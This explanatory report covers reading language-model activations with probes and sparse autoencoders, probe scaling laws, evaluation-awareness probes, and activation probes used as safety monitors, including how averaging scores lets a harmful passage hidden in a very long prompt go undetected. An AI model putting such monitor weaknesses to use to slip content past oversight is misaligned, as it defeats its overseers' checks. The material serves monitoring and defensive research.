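# Reading a Language Model's Internal Activations to Identify the Concepts It Is Using, With and Without Labelled Units

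## Activations, units and what it means for a concept to be engaged

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Along the way it computes very many intermediate values, called activations, which anyone who has the model's weights can record. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains the behaviour of neural networks through their internal computations, use these recordings to work out which concepts a model is using at a given moment, such as the language of the current sentence or whether the reply it is producing is a lie. One practical reason to do this is that a model's output is an incomplete guide to how the model produced it, and reading activations doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

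Two families of methods dominate. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes in the whole list of activations and predicts whether one chosen concept is present, without naming any part of the list. A *sparse autoencoder* first rewrites the list as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers then label each component with a short description and look at which ones are active. Newer methods turn activations directly into sentences. Researchers disagree about whether labelling the components helps, and settling this requires being clear about what activations are and what it would mean for a concept to be engaged in them.

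### From text to activations

A program first cuts the text into *tokens*, words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of *layers*, 32 in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

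Inside a layer, an attention step takes information from the vectors of earlier tokens, which is the only way one position can affect another. A second step works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and converts the result back to the vector's original length before adding it to the stream. The entries of the longer list are the model's *neurons*.

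From here on, an *activation* is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Most readouts take it from the residual stream. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives Llama-3.1-8B 32,000 such vectors, or about 131 million numbers, so anyone reading activations has to choose where to look, and that choice can affect the result. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a user wrote of *not* feeling some emotion, the early-layer reading for that emotion at the word itself was much the same as if the user had affirmed it. By the late layers, the reading had dropped to nearly zero.

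### Why one neuron is often ambiguous

Neurons that respond to only one concept seem to be rare in language models, though some neurons in image networks come close, such as those that respond to curves. Language-model neurons more commonly respond to a mixture of concepts, and researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

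This can happen without losing information, as a code with two neurons shows. Suppose concept A produces the pair (1, 1), concept B produces (1, −1), and the pairs add when both concepts are present.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 when either A or B is present alone, so that value doesn't show which one is present. Neuron 2 has different activations for A and B, but its activation is 0 both when the two concepts occur together and when neither does. Half the sum of the two activations is 1 whenever A is present and 0 whenever it is absent, and half their difference (neuron 1 minus neuron 2) does the same for B. Each concept has a *direction* in the space of possible activations, and neither neuron's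 axis lines up with either direction.

A code of this kind is *distributed*, and a readout that combines many components without naming any of them is a *population readout*. Both ideas come from neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which task variables can still be decoded from the population even after the experimenters exclude every individually selective neuron. It also cites image networks in which manipulating single interpretable units changes the output. The paper recommends treating the choice of what to read, neuron or population, as a hypothesis to test.

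The case against reading single coordinates is stronger still in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a thought experiment about word vectors. If you multiply every vector by an arbitrary invertible matrix and multiply the weights that follow by its inverse, you get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The architecture therefore doesn't favour any particular coordinate, and the same is true of the residual stream. Neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Here, a *unit* is any component that someone can read alone, either a neuron or a *latent*, which is one component of a sparse autoencoder.

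### Superposition

The two-neuron code stores two concepts in two dimensions, but a language model presumably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. *Superposition* is the proposed explanation of how they fit. Each concept has its own direction, but the directions overlap slightly, so when one concept is active, the readings for several others also change slightly.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks that had to pass five features (properties of the input) through two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees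 apart, so a readout aimed at one feature registers about 0.31 when only its neighbour is present at strength 1. The network tolerates or filters out this interference because rare features seldom occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions can fit many more features per dimension with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

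These were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. If it does carry over, a population readout that takes a weighted sum of units may fail to recover a concept even when the concept has a direction. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that this can happen when concepts outnumber dimensions, because separating the overlapping concepts takes a nonlinear step that relies on each concept being rare. Sparse autoencoders are meant to learn the overlapping directions and separate them.

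Not every concept has a single direction, either. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect exceptions, including days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. They conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. Their clearest example of why the definition matters is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. The first linear probes of its activations predicted whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. Later probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the activations had contained the state of the board even though the first probes recovered it poorly.

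### Four claims about one reading

If someone reports that a readout for "fear" is high while a model is answering a message, they might mean any of four things.

- *Fear is in the input.* The message mentions it.
- *Fear is decodable.* Some readout can recover it from the activations.
- *The model represents fear as part of its own state.* The activations carry it as a fact about the speaker whose words the model is producing, the Assistant, and not merely about someone in the text.
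- *The model uses fear.* If the activations did not carry it, the reply would be different.

Deception should be easy to decode from the activations of a model summarising a crime novel, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone. In this report, a concept is *engaged* when it is active in the model's processing and affects what the model does. A high reading alone is evidence of engagement, but it is uncertain how strong that evidence is.

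The study of emotion concepts by Sofroniew and colleagues distinguishes the four within a single model. In one test, a cheerful user reports having taken Tylenol, says that all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Only the dose varies, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. In the late layers, the reading for "terrified" was higher with the larger dose, even on the user's own words. The researchers interpret this as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation. Fear was therefore decodable even though the user neither mentioned nor felt it.

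To look for lasting emotional states, including any of the Assistant's own, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. It picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 71% and 83% of the time in four kinds of scenario and 39% of the time in a fifth, where chance is under 7%, so the emotions were decodable. But when they ran the classifier's directions over a large body of ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the classifier may have learned quirks of its training data. They report no evidence of a persistent emotional state, but leave open that one exists in a form their linear methods would miss. They did find local representations of whichever emotion bears on the text at that point. One set of directions represents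 the current speaker's emotion and another represents the other party's, and the same two sets apply whether the speakers are a human and the Assistant or two invented people.

Local representations can still affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to compute a chess-style Elo rating for each activity. The ratings ranged from about 580 for defrauding the elderly to about 2,460 for being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations while the model read an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The model used these concepts, at least in the sense that adding their vectors changed its choices.

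Other models show the reverse, a concept that can clearly be decoded but is apparently unused. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where nesting depth is an obvious thing to track. Probes recovered depth, even on sequences unlike the training data, but deleting the directions the probes found barely changed the models' behaviour.

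A variable can be decodable from a network's activations even if the network has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly. The readout did no better on a trained network of the same design. The difference appeared only when they measured how much of the variation in the activations the two variables explained, which was about 20% in the random network and over 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights. Their experiments used simulations and image models, but the mathematics behind the result applies to any sufficiently rich set of features.

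### Reverse inference

Brain imaging ran into this problem twenty years ago. A researcher sees activity in a region, recalls that the region is active in studies of reward, and concludes that the subject found the experience rewarding. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, named this *reverse inference* and observed that as a matter of deductive logic it is a fallacy. That reward produces the activity does not mean that the activity implies reward. As a matter of probability it can still carry information, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. For a process X and a pattern of activity Z,

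$$P(X \mid Z) = \frac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}$$

A pattern that accompanies a concept indicates the concept only if the pattern seldom appears without it, so P(Z | not X), the chance of seeing the pattern when the process is absent, must be low.

Poldrack quantified a textbook inference, from activity in Broca's area to language processing. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 166 of the 869 that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5%). If the probability that language was involved is 0.5 before seeing the activity, it should rise to 0.69 afterwards. The ratio of the two percentages, about 2.3, is the *Bayes factor*, and by the usual convention anything below 3 is weak evidence. The result depends just as much on the prior probability. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity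 raises the probability only to 0.2.

In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained ordinary probes on an image model to detect concepts such as "horse". For each concept, they collected the pictures that the probe wrongly flagged as containing it, then trained a second probe to detect those pictures. Across 148 concepts, the second kind of probe identified the concept with 74% accuracy, despite being trained without any examples of it. The ordinary kind reached 81%, and guessing would give 50%. Much of what the ordinary probes detected was evidently other features that tend to appear alongside the concept.

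A similar problem arises in language models. Several groups have trained probes for "evaluation awareness", meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from real use. Tests often have numbered options and stock phrasing, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) finds in one model that such probes may be tracking this format. The remedy is to train probes on examples in which format and context vary independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that a signal of context remains even with such training. Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over Poldrack because they can run a readout over millions of documents and count how often it fires when the concept is absent. Sofroniew and colleagues came to distrust their own classifier after doing this.

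### Two kinds of label

The word "label" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. A *training label* is the yes-or-no answer attached to an example, such as whether a transcript contains a lie. A *unit label* is a short description of what a unit responds to, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", Anthropic researchers' label for a well-known latent in an earlier Claude model.

A probe for lying needs training labels, often thousands of them, but no unit labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its latents without training labels, and a person or another model labels them afterwards by looking at what activates each one. The method without labelled units is therefore usually the heavily supervised one. A probe takes its name from its dataset, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues think this is why people so rarely question the name, since the meaning of a "horse" probe seems settled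 from the start, whereas someone has to work out what a direction found without supervision means.

### Measuring errors

Examples with known answers can also be used to score a readout from any family. Most readouts produce a number for each example, and the user counts numbers above a chosen threshold as detections. The *false positive rate* is the share of examples without the concept that the readout flags. The *false negative rate* is the share of examples with the concept that it misses. Broca's area, considered as a language detector, has a false positive rate of 8.5% and a false negative rate of 81%. The Bayes factor of a detection is one minus the false negative rate, divided by the false positive rate.

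As the threshold rises, the false positive rate falls or stays the same, and the false negative rate rises or stays the same, so a single pair of rates depends on the threshold as well as the readout. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked example with the concept scores higher than a randomly picked example without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83. On the same scores, a threshold of 0.5 misses one of the three positives and flags one of the two negatives, while a threshold of 0.65 misses the same positive and flags no negatives.

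AUROC also does not change with the proportion of positives in the test set. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness, cites this property in adopting AUROC as its main measure. The property makes it easier to compare readouts across datasets, but it can mislead when judging whether a readout is fit for use. For example, if a readout with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% is run on 100,000 conversations, of which 100 contain the concept, it will correctly flag 90 conversations and wrongly flag 999.

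## Probes that read a concept from the whole activation vector

To make a probe, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, record the model's activation for each one at a chosen layer and token, fit a function that separates the two groups, and test it on examples not used in the fitting. For a truth probe, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". They made a false version of each statement by replacing the answer, in this case with "United States Marine Corps". For training, they labelled the false statements 1 and the true ones 0.

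Testing on new examples matters because activations have so many entries. A probe that takes a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries of a Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust, which is enough to separate almost any 4,097 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. How researchers split the examples matters too. Wu and Wei kept both halves of each pair on the same side of the split. They also divided the truth statements by relation (birthplace, political party and so on), so the test statements covered kinds of fact absent from training.

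### Fitting a direction

The simplest probe needs only two averages. If $\mu_1$ is the mean of the activations recorded with the concept present and $\mu_0$ the mean of those recorded without it, the direction is the difference between the two, and the score of a new activation $h$ is its dot product with that direction:

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad s(h) = d \cdot h$$

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which uses such vectors to change models' behaviour, also scales $d$ to length 1. The scaling changes the scores but not their order.

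Suppose activations had only three entries, with class means of (0.8, 0, 0.4) when the concept is present and (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) when it is absent. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the direction (0.6, −0.1, 0). The activation (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.39. The class means score 0.48 and 0.11, so a threshold at their midpoint, 0.295, counts the activation as a detection. This rule is equivalent to assigning each activation to the class with the nearer mean. The squared distances from this activation are 0.19 to the positive mean and 0.38 to the negative one.

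*Logistic regression* also produces one weight per entry, but it chooses the weights to make the predictions as good as possible. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \ln p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the training label of example $i$. The first part penalises confident mistakes heavily. A positive example costs 0.11 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probe gives it 0.01. The second part penalises large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit accidents of the training set.

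Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even with unlimited data. Suppose the first entry of an activation equals the concept (1 if present, 0 if absent) plus an unrelated quantity that varies from text to text, and the second entry equals that unrelated quantity alone. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means is (1, 0), and the unrelated quantity adds noise to every score. Logistic regression will find a direction close to a multiple of (1, −1), which subtracts the noise, but it can overfit more easily when examples are scarce. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts concept vectors with these two methods and three others, including linear regression and principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most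 and uses the training labels to decide which end is positive.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Researchers can't know the best layer in advance, so they usually fit a probe at several and compare. Wu and Wei fitted probes for truth at every layer of Alibaba's seven open Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. With 100,000 training labels, the best layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model at every size, such as layer 19 of 28 in the 7B model. They measured performance by *probe error*, defined as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. At the first layer the error was 0.40 to 0.48. In every model, the error was higher at the last layer than at the best one, by 0.085 in the 1.5B model and 0.018 in the 72B model. A plausible reason is that the final layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which doesn't require keeping every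 property of the text so far. Researchers should choose the layer using examples outside the test set, because the best of 28 scores on the same test examples will be partly due to luck.

Many probes read the activation at the last token, because no earlier activation can reflect the complete text. With 100 training labels, Wu and Wei got lower errors from the last token than from a learned weighting of the last 64 positions. With 10,000 labels, the learned weighting was better by 0.025 to 0.046. How a probe combines scores over many tokens matters most for monitors, which have to handle long conversations.

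A probe can also draw on every layer at once. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fit a direction at each layer, computed one score per layer, and trained a second predictor on the list of scores. They tested this on hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model), using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained and tested probes on question answering, and also applied the resulting directions to a more general set of examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The third row in each group is a *recursive feature machine* (RFM), the nonlinear method they recommend.

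| Layers | Method | Question answering | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | Logistic regression | 92.8 | 71.0 |
| Best single layer | Linear regression | 92.0 | 78.6 |
| Best single layer | RFM | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| All layers | Logistic regression | 93.5 | 81.8 |
| All layers | Linear regression | 92.9 | 84.0 |
| All layers | RFM | 93.8 | 83.7 |

The choice of method hardly mattered on question answering. On the general examples, RFMs beat logistic regression by 11 points when both used a single layer, but most of that advantage disappeared once the linear methods also used all the layers.

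### Nonlinear probes and recursive feature machines

Some concepts are out of reach of any weighted sum. Suppose a concept is present when exactly one of two features, $a$ and $b$, is present. No choice of weights and threshold gets all four combinations right, but the expression $a + b - 2ab$ does, because it includes the product of the two features. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build probes on this idea. They average the activations over all the tokens of a prompt to get one vector $z$, start from a linear probe, and add products of entries:

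$$s = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j + \dots$$

For an activation vector with 4,096 entries, weighting every pair of entries would take almost 17 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues therefore replaced the pairwise sum with a short sum of terms $\lambda_r (u_r \cdot z)^2$. Each term squares the score along one learned direction. They trained these probes to detect harmful requests, using about 87,000 training examples and activations from four models. For some models and categories of harm, accuracy was up to 10% higher than with a linear probe.

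That is the best case, and for other concepts the extra flexibility does not help. Wu and Wei replaced the linear part of their truth probe with a small neural network and trained it on a million examples. AUROC changed by an average of −0.001 across 13 models. Truth may have a more linear representation than the subtler categories of harm, or averaging over tokens may have made the task harder for a linear probe in the study by Oldfield and colleagues, but neither result settles which.

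An RFM is nonlinear when it learns but still produces directions. It repeats two steps. The first fits a predictor $f$ that scores a new activation by its similarity to each of the training activations, where the similarity of $x$ and $z$ is

$$K_M(x, z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{c}\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)}\right)$$

The constant $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ sets which differences count towards distance. At the start $M$ is the identity matrix, and all directions count equally. The second step computes the gradient of $f$ at each training activation, that is, the direction in which a small change would raise the score fastest, and averages the products of these gradients with themselves:

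$$M_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^\top$$

The next round of fitting gives more weight to differences along directions that affected the predictions. After a few rounds, the leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the concept vectors. If $f$ were linear, with weights $w$, the gradient would be $w$ everywhere and $M$ would equal $ww^\top$. Its only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue would be $w$, so the procedure would return the direction of the linear probe. When a concept depends on several directions jointly, $M$ has several large eigenvalues, whereas a difference of means gives only one direction.

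A later version of the study, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, appeared in *Science* in 2026. It mainly adds breadth. The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes, as MIT News reported in *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*: fears, kinds of expert, moods, fondness for particular places, and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", they trained the method on 100 prompts clearly related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Anyone who can write a few hundred prompts about a concept can therefore get a vector for it without searching a list of learned components for a match.

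The researchers also added the vectors back into the activations to change what the models wrote. When they strengthened the "conspiracy theorist" vector, a model asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth replied like a conspiracy theorist. According to UC San Diego, where two of them work, the researchers think their results suggest that models know more than they express. For the personas, this shows only that a model can imitate a conspiracy theorist when someone adds a vector. The concept may have played no part in the model's processing before the intervention.

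### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Comparisons like these depend heavily on the examples. Wu and Wei found that a classifier that only counts words and word pairs scored from 0.70 to 1.00 AUROC across 14 publicly available safety datasets. On half of them, a probe reached 0.90 with only 32 training labels. Data this easy can't show how probes improve with more labels or larger models, so Wu and Wei built six datasets with up to a million labelled examples in each. The examples come in *minimal pairs*, which share all their text except the part that decides the training label.

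In the truth dataset, every false answer is true of someone else, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the label. For general harm, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote harmful requests from public collections and wrote a harmless twin for each. For example, one request asks which printer produces passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and its twin replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". A running count identified words that kept appearing on only one side, and later pairs had to use them on the other. This only partly corrected the imbalance. After a final round of edits, the word "never" still appeared on the harmful side alone in 7,377 more pairs than on the harmless side alone, out of roughly 523,000 pairs. Although these are called minimal pairs, the median harm pair differs by seven words.

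Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on 20 language models from five families, none of which had yet been trained to act as an assistant. The first is logistic regression on the last token at one layer. The second, which they call CC++ after the Anthropic monitoring system it comes from, reads every layer and scores every token. On the 7B model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. They varied the number of training labels from 32 to a million.

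The results for CC++ on Qwen2.5 differ widely between tasks. The third column gives the number of training labels the 7B model needed to reach an error of 0.15. The last column gives the factor by which each doubling of model size multiplied the error when labels were plentiful.

| Task | What differs within a pair | Labels needed | Factor per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | The words that make a request harmful | 330 | 0.75 |
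| Sycophancy | The claim that the user makes and the assistant agrees with | 1,400 | 0.75 |
| Prompt injection | A request hidden in the same document or tool output | 1,600 | 0.88 |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown beside the same content | 11,000 | 0.89 |
| Truth | The answer | 16,000 | 0.86 |
| Jailbreak | A request inside the same wrapper of persuasive or encoded text | 61,000 | 0.87 |

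### Two scaling laws

On truth, with a million training labels, the CC++ error fell from 0.18 for the 0.5B model to 0.056 for the 72B model. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the seven errors lie close to a straight line, which means that error falls as a power of model size:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A = 0.15$ is the fitted error of a 1B model, and $\alpha = 0.22$. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by $2^{-0.22}$, or about 0.86. Wu and Wei call $E(N)$ the floor because the error for a model of that size approaches it as the number of training labels grows.

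The second law gives the approach to the floor. With no training labels the error is 0.5, and the distance still to cover shrinks as the number of labels $D$ grows:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The fitted constant is $B = 3{,}400$. For a 7B model, the error floor is 0.15 × 7<sup>−0.22</sup>, or about 0.098, which is 0.402 below the error of 0.5 predicted with no labels. With 1,000 training labels, $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 2,646, so 3,400 / 6,046, or 56%, of that gap remains. The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.56 × 0.402, or about 0.32. With 100,000 labels, only 1.3% of the gap remains and the predicted error is 0.10. Increasing the number of labels to 1,000,000 would lower it by less than 0.005.

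Half the distance to the floor is covered when $D$ equals $B/\sqrt{N}$, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to get equally far towards its own, lower floor. When each model is fitted separately, the halfway point is about 8,200 labels for the 0.5B model and 240 for the 72B model. The larger model needs fewer labels even though its CC++ probe has thirty times as many weights.

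Both laws also fit the other families and tasks, but the constants vary a lot. On the truth task, doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, and $B$ ranges from about 400 to 3,400. The last-token probe needs one more constant because its error falls more gradually as labels are added. It does better than CC++ when labels are few, and on most families it is close behind CC++ when labels are plentiful. For the 32B model on the truth task, laws fitted to smaller models predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and the measured curves cross at 9,100.

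The formula fits individual models less closely. The 7B model needed 6,200 training labels to reach an error of 0.20 and 16,000 to reach 0.15, while the formula gives about 3,800 and 8,600. With a million labels, its error was still slightly above 0.10.

### How well the laws extrapolate

Such laws are useful for predicting how well a probe will do on a model before anyone trains it. Wu and Wei fitted them to at least the three smallest models of a family and predicted the probe's error on the next size up. With the largest number of training labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit put 54% of predictions within 0.02. Over whole learning curves, from 32 labels upwards, the laws put only 47% within 0.02.

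A miss of 0.02 is substantial when the error itself is around 0.1. In relative terms, the median prediction at the largest number of labels was off by 19%, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one. The laws are therefore only modestly better than assuming no change over a single step in size, but their advantage is greater over larger jumps. From the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, up to 3B, the size law predicted the errors of the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

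The laws' constants come from base models, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a deployed assistant. When Wu and Wei trained last-token truth probes on the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, the errors were lower than the base-model laws predicted in all 56 combinations of model size and label count, by 0.084 on average. Refitting the laws to the smaller assistant models made them usable again. A useful forecast seems to require at least a fit to a few small models of the same kind as the one being monitored.

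### What a trained direction says about the concept

To reach a low error on the truth dataset, a probe has to rely on knowledge stored in the model's weights, because nothing in the sentence about Bruce Darnell, for example, shows which service he joined. Wu and Wei also probed one 7B model, OLMo-3, at several points in its training. The error with a million labels fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. The activations had the same number of dimensions throughout, so the drop isn't the width effect that Kutluozen and colleagues found in untrained networks.

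A probe's name may not accurately describe what it detects. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant agrees with the user in every example, and the training label records whether the user's claim was false. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting false claims, without detecting whether the assistant is trying to please the user. Similarly, both halves of every prompt-injection pair contain an injected request, and only its harmfulness varies, so the resulting probe detects harmful requests inside documents and isn't trained to detect injection itself. These datasets are sensible choices for measuring scaling, but someone relying on the probes' names would expect them to catch cases they weren't trained to detect. Minimal pairs make this problem easier to see because the difference between the halves defines exactly what the probe had to learn.

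The weights also don't show where in the activation the concept is. In the earlier example with the noisy first entry, logistic regression gave the second entry as much weight as the first, although the second carried no information about the concept by itself. Adding the logistic direction to an activation would change both entries, but texts with and without the concept differ on average only in the first. Two probes can therefore have similar accuracy and point in different directions, and a direction that detects the concept well may not accurately describe how the model represents it.

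Whether the model uses the direction is a separate question, as it was for nesting depth in the bracket-sequence models. A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret, because the probe may have had too few training labels. Wu and Wei's error on the 7B model was 0.20 with 6,200 labels and 0.15 with 16,000, although the model's activations were the same. Someone with only a few hundred labels could easily have concluded that the activations contained no usable information about whether a statement was true.

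## Running probes as monitors on deployed models

A probe becomes a *monitor* when it runs on live traffic and a score above a threshold triggers an action, such as refusing a dangerous request or sending the conversation for a closer check. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost of the service, because the deployed model has already computed the activations. Having a second language model read every conversation instead can double the cost if that model is about as capable as the deployed one.

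Many monitors only require that the concept be decodable. A probe that reliably detects requests for help with cyberattacks is useful even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe found. The harder practical requirements are that the monitor rarely flags ordinary traffic and that its threshold keeps working on inputs much longer than the training examples and after updates to the model.

### From token scores to one decision

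As the model processes a message of $n$ tokens, the monitor takes each token's activation $h_t$ at a chosen layer and computes a score, $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$, using the weights from training. It then combines the $n$ scores into one score $S$ and compares $S$ with the threshold to determine whether to act. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining the scores.

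- The *mean* counts every token equally: $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$.
- The *exponential moving average* (EMA) is a running score in which older tokens count for less and less. It starts at $e_0 = 0$ and updates as $e_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}$. The combined score $S$ is the highest $e_t$ in the message.
- *Attention weighting* learns which tokens matter. One learned vector $q$ sets the weights and another, $v$, sets the scores: $S = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot h_t)$, where $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$.
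- The *maximum* uses the highest-scoring token alone: $S = \max_t s_t$.
- The *maximum of rolling means* averages every run of $T$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest average: $S = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} s_{i+k}$.

The table shows how much the choice matters in an example where a harmful passage has ten tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. It gives $S$ for a short and a long text containing the passage, and for a long harmless text in which a single token scores 5. The example uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and $T = 10$, and for attention weighting it assumes that $q \cdot h_t$ is 5 for the high-scoring tokens and 0 for the rest.

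| Text | Mean | EMA | Attention | Maximum | Rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage, 20 tokens in all | 2.00 | 4.99 | 4.96 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Harmful passage, 100,000 tokens in all | −1.00 | 4.99 | −0.91 | 5 | 5.0 |
| One stray token, 100,000 tokens in all | −1.00 | 2.00 | −0.99 | 5 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean detects the passage only if it makes up more than a sixth of the text. Attention weighting works with more padding, but its weights must add up to 1, so each harmless token takes a little weight away from the passage. In this example, it fails with more than about 7,400 harmless tokens.

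The maximum avoids this dilution, but it is more likely to cause a false alarm on a long text, because each additional token is another chance of a stray high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would trigger the monitor 59% of the time. The EMA and the rolling means are compromises, since several neighbouring tokens have to score highly to produce a high average.

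### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on four kinds of harmless prompt and five kinds of attack. The harmless prompts included ordinary short requests, coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories (averaging more than 900,000 tokens), and "hard negatives", which are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The attacks included short requests, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and requests placed in code as long as those repositories.

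The researchers trained most of the probes without any long prompts, so the long test sets show whether a probe generalises to them. They chose each probe's threshold on separate validation prompts by minimising a weighted average of its errors,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i E_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This reflects how rare attacks are and how much the researchers wanted to avoid flagging ordinary users.

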